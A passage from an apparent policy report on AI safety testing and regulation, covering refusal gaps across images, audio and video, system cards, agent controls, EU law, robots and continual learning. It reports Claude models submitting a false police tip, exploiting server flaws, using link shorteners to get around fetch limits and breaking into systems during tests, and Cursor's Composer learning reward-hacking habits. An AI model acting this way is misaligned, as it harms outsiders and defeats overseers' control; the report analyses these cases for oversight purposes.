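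Li and colleagues also searched the models for neurons (single numbers computed within the network) that drive refusal. They found 48 to 130 per model for text, under 0.01% of the total, and between zero and nine for pictures. Silencing the text neurons lowered refusals of harmful written requests by 43 percentage points on average, and refusals of neutral questions about harmful pictures by 20 points. Silencing the picture neurons often had a large effect on pictures like those used to find them, but little consistent effect on others. The models may have learned to recognise features of particular image collections rather than harm in general.

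This helps explain why refusals can partly transfer. A model seems to use many of the same internal mechanisms for text and images, but images activate them less reliably. The finding covers only the language-model part of each system, so a safety mechanism inside an image encoder would not have shown up.

### Can training on text alone be enough?

If a model uses some of the same mechanisms to refuse harmful requests in images and in text, further safety training in text might help with both. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested a related method called unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing a certain kind of material. They applied it to the language model, using only text, and left the encoder and connector unchanged. The models also gave fewer harmful answers to inputs that combined images and text, and they kept their normal abilities.

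Chakraborty and colleagues then repeated the training with data that included images, which made little difference. The number of kinds of harm the data covered mattered more, so a broad set of harmful texts worked better than a narrower set with images. Since image data also cost more to collect and train on, they recommended staying with text.

Unlearning done in text could plausibly carry over to images, even though refusals transfer unevenly. To refuse, a model must first recognise that a request is harmful, and the modality gap can interfere with that. Unlearning acts on what the model writes, and the same language model writes the answer whether the question came in words or pictures.

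Later research supports part of the result. *MMAligner* gives evidence that the text-trained boundary stays active, and Li and colleagues' text neurons also had an effect on questions about pictures. But no later study appears to have repeated the unlearning experiment on current models, and Li and colleagues think closing the gap will probably require safety training applied directly to visual representations. The unlearning result and their view could both be right. Text-only unlearning might remove much of the dangerous writing while leaving the model poor at recognizing what a picture shows. It would also do little for a model whose harmful output is a picture, as Grok's was.

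### Speech, video and generated pictures

Evidence on speech is more limited. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compares answers to the same prompts in text and audio from two models, Microsoft's Phi4 and Alibaba's Qwen2. Phi4 tended to give more toxic answers to audio and Qwen2 to text, although neither difference was very large. Phi4 refused more often than Qwen2 overall. Refusal rates varied greatly by subject and were higher for drug abuse, financial crime and privacy violations. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but Qwen2's results show that models are not always less safe in speech than in text.

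For video, the tool used to measure safety is a problem as well as the models. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), researchers applied the refusal direction found in text to image and video inputs. They scored answers to one set of harmful pictures with a safety classifier that reads only text, so they gave it the written prompt behind each picture instead of the picture. They consider the prompt a reasonable proxy because it conveys the harmful intent, but it would be a poor one where the danger lies in a visual detail that the prompt doesn't mention.

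Models that generate images can also learn to refuse a word without learning to refuse the subject it stands for. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained models to refuse to draw feet, a harmless stand-in for a forbidden subject. The models refused most prompts that contained the word "feet". But when a prompt used a rare expression for feet, all but one of the models never refused, and they could still draw them.

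The researchers trained each model three times from different random starting points, and refusal rates varied significantly between runs. Whether the refusal extended to the rare expression therefore depended partly on chance. A developer who did not know the expression would not have thought to test it.

*UniSAFE* (2026) covers models that both read and produce several media. It distinguishes model-level refusals, in which the model declines in words, from system-level refusals, in which something around the model blocks the request and returns an error or nothing. None of the open models in the test refused unsafe inputs in either way. Among commercial systems, GPT-5 had a higher rate of non-harmful results than Gemini 2.5 on every task, mostly because it refused more. The distinction matters to regulators because a company that obtains only the model does not get the filters in the original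 developer's service.

### When harmless parts combine

In the examples so far, at least one part of the input was harmful by itself, but a picture and a question can also be harmful only in combination. Suppose a user photographs two bottles of cleaning fluid and asks, "Can I use these together on the bath?" If the two products react to give off a toxic gas, "yes" is a dangerous answer. Similarly, the question "When would nobody be home?" becomes worrying when it comes with a photograph of a house. A filter that checks the picture and the words separately would pass both.

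*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced a benchmark of such cases in nine areas, including self-harm, illegal activity and privacy. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) cites some of its successors. One covers hazards in daily life. Another, *VLSU* (2025), has 8,187 combinations of images and text in 15 categories of harm. Eleven models judged how safe each combination was. They were right more than 90% of the time when the image or the text alone made the answer clear, but only 20% to 55% of the time when they had to consider both together. In about a third of the errors on combinations, the model had correctly judged the image and the text separately.

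That last result suggests a different failure from the modality gap. A model can interpret the picture and the sentence correctly and still miss what they imply together. Aligning image and text vectors more closely might not fix this, because neither vector contains harmful content that would trigger a refusal.

Filters have the same difficulty. NVIDIA built *Nemotron 3 Content Safety 4B*, a filter for text and images in several languages, partly because the meaning of text paired with an image is often "non-additive", so it cannot be worked out by combining separate judgements of the text and the image.

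Testing quickly gets harder as a model handles more media. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes a model that takes text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. Those four kinds of input can appear in 15 combinations (2⁴ − 1), 11 of which mix media. A recording that is harmless alone might be harmful when paired with a particular photograph, and testing audio and images separately would miss the problem.

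### What the system cards report

Buyers and regulators who want to know how a particular product performs have to rely largely on its system card. The 2026 cards differ in how they cover media.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports how often the model responded safely to disallowed requests that combined text and images. OpenAI had introduced these tests with ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

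The vision section does not compare these requests with matching text-only ones, so readers cannot tell how much safety, if any, is lost when a request includes a picture. It also does not report how often Astra refuses harmless requests with pictures. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models, but Li and colleagues' results show why that might not hold for requests with pictures.

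Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports tests with harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of single harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. On the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds its own instructions, it gave a harmless response to 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones.

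The description of the tests does not state whether any prompt contained an image. The card's capability tests, which include reading charts and operating a computer through its screen, have a section headed "Multimodal", but the section on harmful requests has no such heading. The safety summaries on Anthropic's website for the Claude 5.5 models, all of which accept images, also do not separate results by medium. The 99.53% rate is therefore good evidence about the mix of prompts tested, but weaker evidence about images.

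Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) lists safety results for text, for several languages and for text responses to images. The model also accepts audio and video, and its image results don't show how safely it handles either. By autumn, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed separate cards for Gemini 4 Argon, the Gemini 3.8 Audio models and the video generator Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. Separate cards suit separate products, but they make it harder to compare how one model handles the same request in different media.

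Developers can test by medium when they see one medium as the main new feature. OpenAI's 2024 *GPT-4o System Card* concentrated on speech-to-speech conversation and also covered text and images. Developers have little legal reason to do this routinely. Illinois requires them to list output modalities, but they can complete that list without publishing a refusal rate for any of them.

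## What changes when the system acts instead of answering?

The refusal rates in system cards measure answers, but an agent can cause harm before it replies. An agent arranging a business trip might open twenty web pages, fill in six forms and pay with the wrong person's card before it reports that the trip is booked.

A tester therefore has to judge the whole sequence of actions, and long sequences give small error rates more chances to do damage. If each action has a probability *p* of going beyond what the user authorised, and the actions are independent, the probability of at least one such action in *n* steps is

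1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaching a rule and errors are independent, a task of 200 actions has about an 18% chance of containing a breach. Real errors tend to cluster, because an agent that has misread its task will keep acting on the misreading. The same number of breaches is then concentrated in fewer tasks.

A sequence of actions can also do harm even when no single action would. If CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, worked inside a bank, it might read a customer list, compress the file to save space and upload it to an outside service that it normally uses for test data. Each action is routine, but together they leak the bank's customer data. Checking actions one at a time would miss this, so monitors need to track what the agent has already done.

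### Singapore's two frameworks

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written guidance for both systems that answer and systems that act. Its May 2024 framework for generative AI covers nine areas, including training data, testing, incident reporting, security and the marking of synthetic content. Most of the advice concerns the model and what it produces. For instance, developers should publish safety information in a standard form, as food companies do on their labels.

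The January 2026 framework for agents starts from what a particular organisation lets an agent do. IMDA advises organisations to choose suitable tasks, limit the agent's powers in advance, decide where a person must give approval, test and monitor the agent throughout its life, and train its users. Both frameworks are voluntary. The agent framework still recommends testing before release, but adds several controls that were hardly needed for a chat model.

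Permissions determine which tools and data an agent can use, and whether it can change the data or only read them. A permission differs from an instruction in the system prompt, which the model may misread or ignore. If the bank gives CodeBot a database account that cannot delete records, CodeBot cannot delete them, whatever it concludes about its task.

An agent also needs its own identity. If CodeBot logs in as a bank employee, the bank's records will show its actions as that employee's. IMDA recommends linking each agent's identity to a responsible person or department. This was rarely a problem with chat models, because the person who used the answer took any action themselves.

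Action logs record each tool use and its result. A transcript of the conversation is not enough, because the agent's summary of its work may be wrong.

An action deserves more checking if it is hard to undo. CodeBot can draft an email without much risk, but it cannot recall one that a customer has read. IMDA lists reversibility as a factor in an agent's risk and suggests human approval before irreversible steps. But someone who approves hundreds of routine actions a day will probably stop reading them, a problem IMDA discusses as automation bias.

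Finally, someone must be able to stop the task. Closing a chat window does no damage, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave some records in both places and others in neither. A company therefore has to plan for a safe stopping state as well as a stop command. Software can also stop the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It works as an output filter, but it acts before the tool runs, when the harm can still be prevented. When it flags an action, it blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person.

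### A false tip to the police

An incident in Philadelphia in 2026 involved almost all of these controls. On 18 July, Anthropic was running an automated test with Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses and developers. The model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page described a real unsolved homicide and had a form for tips to the police. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness and submitted it.

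In its tip to Philadelphia police, the Claude model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on a website. The website contained no description of the perpetrator, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes. The same sentences would have harmed nobody if the model had shown them to a tester as an example of what a witness might write.

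Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, type in personal data or make destructive submissions, but it had not banned filling in and sending forms altogether. A technical block on all submissions would have stopped the model from submitting the police form, even if no one had foreseen that it might. The quoted message included no notice to the police that a machine had written it. If a detective had already spent a day on the tip, Anthropic could not have fully reversed the submission. In this case, the notification email went to spam and the police did not pass the tip on for investigation.

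Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and disclosed it publicly on 9 October. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Of the 83 days between the submission and the disclosure, 72 passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. A 72-hour reporting deadline like the one in Illinois would not have helped during that time, because it would not yet have started to run. A false tip is also far below the thresholds for catastrophic harm in the American state laws.

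The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it uses to fetch webpages. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each of them, briefed the White House, and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

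Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the break-ins it reported earlier. That fairly describes the known outcomes. But a spam filter unrelated to Anthropic's safeguards helped keep the Philadelphia case minor, so the small impact is weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

The earlier break-ins also show how hard it is to use logs at this scale. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The search missed a group of transcripts, which in August 2026 turned out to include a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan looked for signs of internet access,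 such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No human team could read that many logs, so the result depends on how well one Claude model recognises misconduct by another.

### When nobody assigned the purpose

The EU AI Act requires some of the controls that IMDA recommends. Providers must design high-risk systems to keep logs automatically and to let a person interrupt them. But outside regulated products such as machines and medical devices, a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in recruitment, education and law enforcement.

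*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr's paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies this rule to a series of cases. In the simplest, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool on it that filters and ranks job applicants. This changes the system's purpose to one on the list, so under Article 25(1)(c) the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the full duties, including an assessment of whether the system conforms to the Act.

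The Act is less clear when a general assistant contributes to a listed purpose, because it does not specify how large the contribution has to be. For example, a company gives all its staff an assistant, and people in the personnel department begin to use it to summarise CVs. Some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees, although they still do the ranking themselves. Similarly, university lecturers might use an assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the students' answers by hand against those solutions.

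An agent may even serve such a purpose without anyone having decided to use it that way. Imagine a manager who gives an agent access to email, calendars and shared files and asks it to clear a backlog. The backlog includes 80 job applications. The agent reads them, invites twelve people to interviews and rejects the others. A program built to do this would be high-risk. But the provider sold this one as a general assistant, the company installed it as one, and the manager only wanted the backlog cleared. Article 25(1)(c) is designed for someone who changes a system's purpose, and here it is hard to identify anyone who did.

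As a result, 68 people may lose a chance at a job through a process that nobody assessed for bias. The Act's rule on substantial modification also does little to help, because it compares a changed system with the version originally assessed, and a general assistant has no such version.

CERRE asks the EU's AI Office for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation in which it acts, but does not propose a division. If a small contribution to a listed purpose were enough, a university could become the provider of a high-risk system because a lecturer used it to draft an exam. But companies could avoid the rules by giving agents vague tasks if only a deliberate decision counted. The think tank received support or input for the project from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high threshold. The gap follows from the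 wording of the Act, though, so it exists whatever those companies think.

Permissions could close part of this gap. A company could deny its agent access to job applications, or require approval before the agent writes to an applicant, so that a person again decides what the agent is used for. But applications also arrive in ordinary mailboxes, where an access rule may not recognise them. A monitor that checked what each action does, and paused the agent when it began to rank people for a job, would fit the problem better. Regulators could use the same approach and classify an agent by its actual effects as well as its stated purpose. That would cover an agent that drifts into screening applicants, though sometimes only after it had sent the first rejections.

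### Harm before release

The Philadelphia tip raises a different legal problem because it happened during a test, and a test of an agent can affect people who don't know it is happening. Most duties in AI law begin when a company releases a product. The AI Act, for example, applies to systems and models that a company places on the market or puts into service. This made sense for chat models, because when a model in a laboratory gives a tester instructions for making a weapon, the tester records the failure and the answer goes no further.

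All four break-ins that Anthropic found happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to models on general release, which is normal when measuring a model's full ability but also removes some of the protection for people outside the test.

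Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market, but it does not exempt "testing in real-world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the law. This exception may cover a model that accidentally escapes a simulation and hacks a real company. The developer could argue that it does not, because the developer planned a simulation and hacking strangers was never the purpose. A regulator could reply that the conditions were real even though the developer had planned a simulation.

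The police tip would be harder to exempt. Anthropic chose to send the model to live webpages, and Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, so this was not a pre-release test. A European regulator may care little about a form in Philadelphia, but the webpages were selected at random and could as easily have included a European one.

Article 60 allows providers to test high-risk systems in the real world, but they need a test plan, registration, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved. CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models, although companies regularly test these on the public. They put unreleased models on comparison websites, give selected customers private previews, or send some users of an existing service to a new version. CERRE warns that treating all such tests as releases would burden developers heavily, while a loose reading of the exemption would weaken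 the Act. It is also unclear how the consent rule could work for an agent on the open web, where the people affected may include anyone whose site it visits.

The European Commission may soon have to take a position. In October 2026, its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews account cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests concern the Anthropic break-ins and an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

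Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies in such cases.

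The dispute is about how Articles 55 and 2(8) of the Act fit together. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. A test environment with an unnoticed internet connection looks like a breach of that requirement. But if Article 2(8) excludes testing before release from the whole Act, Article 55 does not apply to such testing. The Commission's position would be stronger if the model was already on the market, or if the incident revealed a weakness in how the company manages the risks of its released models.

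### From tokens to movement

Robots extend the same problem to physical actions. Many recent ones use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. For example, Google DeepMind made RT-2 in 2023 by taking a model that could already answer questions about pictures and training it further on recordings of robots at work, with the movements written as tokens.

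Each RT-2 action consists of eight numbers. One marks whether the task is finished, three give the change in the hand's position, three give its rotation and the last controls the gripper. The developers divided the range of each movement into 256 steps. If the hand could move up to 5 centimetres in either direction, one step would be about 0.4 millimetres. The model processes a camera image and produces eight tokens, the robot moves, and the cycle repeats with a new image. The largest version did this one to three times a second. Newer designs, such as Physical Intelligence's π0, produce short runs of continuous movement at up to 50 positions a second.

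Output filters are hard to apply to a robot's commands because the harm depends on the robot's surroundings. The tokens for "move the hand 3 centimetres left" contain no forbidden content, but the movement could injure a child whose face is in the way. A filter would have to interpret the scene and predict the result within a fraction of a second. Stopping a robot is also more complicated than stopping software. A robot arm that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil remains dangerous, and a walking robot may fall over if someone cuts the power.

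Robot makers have long managed collisions by limiting speed and force, which works whatever commands the model issues. Such limits do not stop a robot from gently putting a metal bowl in a microwave oven and switching it on. *SafeAgentBench*, a 2024 benchmark by Yin and colleagues, tests judgement about such dangers. It consists of 750 tasks in a simulated home, some safe and some involving one of ten kinds of hazard, such as fire or electric shock. An agent built on a language model plans each task from 17 basic actions, such as picking up an object or turning on an appliance.

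The researchers tested nine agent designs. The most cautious refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions, and replacing the language model inside an agent made no notable difference. These agents used models from 2024, and today's may do better. The test also covers only planning, so a robot that passed it could still spill boiling water. But the result shows a weakness in relying on refusals learned from text, because dangerous household instructions often sound like ordinary housework, unlike a request for help with a poison.

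In a different test, models did better at judging situations than these agents did at refusing tasks. Sermanet and colleagues (2025) built the ASIMOV benchmark partly from hospital records of injuries and asked models whether robot behaviour was desirable. When the models were given written rules, their judgements matched people's in up to 84.3% of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a robot might benefit from a separate model that checks each plan before the robot acts on it.

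### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An example would be a camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near and improves its recognition of people as it works. The manufacturer cannot certify such a component alone, so a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government, must assess it. If the learning safety system is built into a machine, the notified body must assess that system but not the rest of the machine.

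The regulation also requires the control systems of self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy to stop the machine from acting beyond its defined task and movement space. They must record data about safety decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. These requirements are close to the permissions, logs and power to intervene that IMDA recommends for software agents, but they are legally binding. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards from how the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve.

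The compulsory outside assessment covers less than this may suggest. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that learned during training and was then frozen. CERRE also points out that a safety component under this law must be something the machine can function without, or that normal components can replace. A vision-language-action model that moves the robot hardly fits that definition. If a separate, conventional system stops the robot near people, the manufacturer could probably avoid the outside assessment for the model that chooses the robot's movements.

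The European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation through the Digital Omnibus in July 2026. The Omnibus narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only assist users, improve performance, automate work or add convenience do not qualify. A household robot's main model could easily fall into that group, even though its mistakes can injure someone. The original definition also covered components whose failure endangers people, which describes such a model much better.

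Under the deal negotiators reached in May, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission would instead add requirements for AI under the Machinery Regulation. This would spare robot makers from following two overlapping sets of rules. How well people are protected from learning robots would also depend heavily on what the Commission writes.

### Older tools that still work

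Tests for dangerous knowledge remain useful, because an agent with the knowledge to make a pathogen more infectious is dangerous whether it explains the method or carries it out. The tester should give the agent the same tools it will have in use, since it could look up missing information online. A developer may tolerate some of the knowledge that a test finds because the user would still need laboratory skills, but a robot that can handle the equipment weakens that argument.

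Cybersecurity tests carry over especially well because they already measure actions instead of answers. They need better containment, as the incidents of 2026 showed. Refusal training still helps when someone openly states a harmful purpose, but it would not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, which nobody had asked for.

The compute threshold can be applied to robots unchanged, but it would miss most of them. OpenVLA, an open robot model from 2024 with 7 billion parameters, took about 21,500 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s to train on robot data. Even at the chips' full speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is about 2.4 × 10²² operations. Training the underlying language model took roughly another 8.4 × 10²². The total is about a thousandth of the American state laws' threshold of 10²⁶. A robot's motor strength and how close it works to people may be better measures of danger than the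 size of its training run.

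## In what ways does a system change after release?

A system on the market can change because its developer decides to alter it, or because people use it. Changes through use can happen without anyone choosing them, and they may change the same product differently for each user.

### Changes a developer decides on

The maker of CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, can alter it in four main ways after release. The most obvious is to replace the model with a new version. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, did this when it released Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company scaled up training and gave the model more complex practice tasks. It also worked on the model's communication style and on how much effort the model puts into a task. Existing benchmarks do not capture either quality well, so a buyer who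 compared only benchmark scores could miss these changes.

The other three ways do not change the weights. A new system prompt can affect every answer from the next conversation onwards. A new filter changes which requests and answers get through. A new tool changes what the system can do, so CodeBot becomes more dangerous when its maker connects it to a bank's payment software.

All four are deliberate, and the developer can usually reverse them. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore treat new releases separately from continual learning, in which a system's own experience after release changes its behaviour. They also do not count one-off fine-tuning by a user as continual learning, because the system is not adapting continuously and autonomously to experience.

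A planned change can also use data from users, as when a developer trains the next version on their feedback. But Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that praising a model during a chat does not affect its weights, because developers adjust the weights in large steps before release.

### Four levels

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems into four levels by where the effects of experience are kept. Suppose a programmer asks CodeBot for payment code, and CodeBot uses version 3 of a software library. The programmer replies that the company has moved to version 4.

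If CodeBot is frozen, the correction doesn't affect later answers. If the programmer asks for more payment code, they get version 3 again.

With in-context learning, the correction stays in the context window, so CodeBot uses version 4 for the rest of the session. When the programmer opens a new session the next morning, CodeBot goes back to using version 3. Almost every chatbot works at least at this level.

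With storage-based learning, CodeBot writes a note about version 4 to an external store and reads it in later sessions, while its weights stay the same. Chatbot memories work this way, as do agents that edit their own instruction files. Storage-based learning can improve a system's work as well as its recall of personal details. For example, *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents with frozen weights that learn from feedback after release.

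In parameter-based learning, the correction changes the model's weights, so CodeBot now tends to choose version 4 without needing a note. Pacchiardi and colleagues also include changes to an agent's architecture at this level, such as rearranging the models inside it. One product can combine several levels.

The earlier notation, in which *z* is the system's internal state and *x* its input, can describe all four once it includes how the state changes. After the system produces an output *y*, it gets feedback *r* from its surroundings. If *U* stands for the update mechanism, then

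*z*<sub>new</sub> = *U*(*z*<sub>old</sub>, *x*, *y*, *r*),

and the system draws its next output from p(· | *z*<sub>new</sub>, *x*<sub>next</sub>). In the example, *x* is the request for payment code, *y* is the code with version 3, and *r* is the programmer's correction. A frozen CodeBot might choose version 3 with a probability of 90% every time. After an update, the probability might fall to 5% for exactly the same request. The levels differ in what *U* can alter. In a frozen system it alters nothing, and at the other levels it can add to the context window, write to the store or change the weights.

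The system's outputs also influence what it experiences next. If CodeBot proposes a particular database design, the programmer's next ten questions will probably be about that design. An agent has even more influence, because it chooses which tools to call and therefore which results it learns from. Two identical copies of CodeBot could develop differently after a single chance difference in an early answer. For this reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how a system changes as it learns, as well as its starting point.

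### How long a change lasts and who can undo it

The level matters to a regulator mainly because it determines how long a change lasts, whether anyone can find and remove it, and how many people it affects.

| Level | Where the change is | How long it lasts | Can a person read and delete it? | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No change | Not applicable | Not applicable | Nobody |
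| In-context | Context window | Until the session ends | Yes, the conversation is readable and the user can close it | The user of that session |
| Storage-based | External store | Until someone deletes or overwrites it | Usually, if the store holds ordinary text | One user, or everyone who shares the store |
| Parameter-based | Weights or architecture | Until later training overwrites it or the developer restores an older copy | Not reliably | One user, or everyone who uses the model |

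The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes most sharply between the last two levels. Someone can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but to remove a harmful pattern the system has learned, they would have to alter exactly the right weights, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. The model also has no separate safety component that a developer could lock before letting the rest of it learn.

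The contrast generally holds, but deleting a stored note doesn't remove what the system has already produced from it. If CodeBot has been reading a bad note for a month, it may have written other notes based on it, along with code that the company now runs.

Changes to weights can also be easier to reverse than the comparison suggests. A developer with an older copy of the model can restore it, though this discards everything the model has learned since. Some systems store what they learn about a user in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. The developer can then delete the whole adapter. Neither method lets the developer remove one bad lesson while keeping the good ones.

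A model may also retain information that it no longer seems to have. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 20 invented facts, one after another, including one about a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. After training on the last fact, they asked the model new questions about the first 19.

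The result depended heavily on the training examples. The model answered only 1% of the questions correctly when each fact was taught as one repeated sentence, but 46% when each fact was taught with 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. A second experiment tested separately how much the teaching of the original fact and the teaching of later facts mattered. After learning ten later facts from varied examples, the model could answer 44% to 48% of questions about the original fact, compared with 8% to 9% when the later facts were taught as repeated sentences. How the original fact was taught made no clear difference. In a model that learns from all its users, one user's correction could therefore be lost because of how the developer trains the model on another user's later correction.

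O'Neill and colleagues then looked at 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact it had been taught by repetition. They measured the log-probability the model gave to a sentence stating the fact. Learning the fact had raised this log-probability, and a median of 69% of the increase remained. If the fact had been a customer's medical diagnosis, the model's failure to answer questions about it would have been poor evidence that the developer had erased it.

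Who a change affects depends on whether the developer has the system learn separately for each user or centrally for everyone. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that both stores and weights can change in either way. A bad change to one programmer's copy of CodeBot harms fewer people, but outside testers, who do not have that copy, are unlikely to see it. A bad central change reaches every customer, though a tester can look for it in any copy. Central learning also lets some users change the product for others. Transformer warns that bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated after every piece of feedback, and that even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training after enough updates.

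### Cursor's training loop

Cursor has described in detail how it uses its customers' reactions to change the weights of commercial models. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer can press a key to accept. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, which gave Cursor a great deal of data on which suggestions people accepted.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

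0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Training for a high reward therefore teaches the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Each adjustment to the weights requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to customers before adjusting the weights again. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request was therefore almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but users had fewer bad ones to ignore.

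Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Most training for such agents takes place in simulated software projects. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so they train Composer on its interactions with real users instead.

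Each round starts with the version of Composer that customers are using. Software in the editor records how they respond to it, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions. Cursor converts the responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs its test suites on the new version to check that the model has not become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and begins again. A round takes about five hours, so customers could in principle get four or five different models in a day.

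Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, giving each version to a different group of users. Composer's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are useful but modest, and they are all in speed or satisfaction. They don't show whether the code is secure, because a programmer may be happy to keep code that contains a security flaw.

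The training also taught Composer two ways of avoiding bad rewards without doing better work. In the first, it deliberately made broken tool calls. A tool call is a command, such as one to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so a broken call led to no negative reward. On tasks Composer was likely to fail, a valid attempt often did. Training made these failed attempts less likely, so broken calls became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

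The second habit looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalised for code it did not write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward stopped Composer from asking them ever more often. If this had continued, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

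They argue that real users make this kind of cheating easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but customers who need working code complain. This is convincing for faults that customers notice and dislike. It doesn't help with hidden faults or with customers who want something harmful, since someone who asks an agent for malware and gets it has no reason to complain.

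### Does the loop make Composer self-updating?

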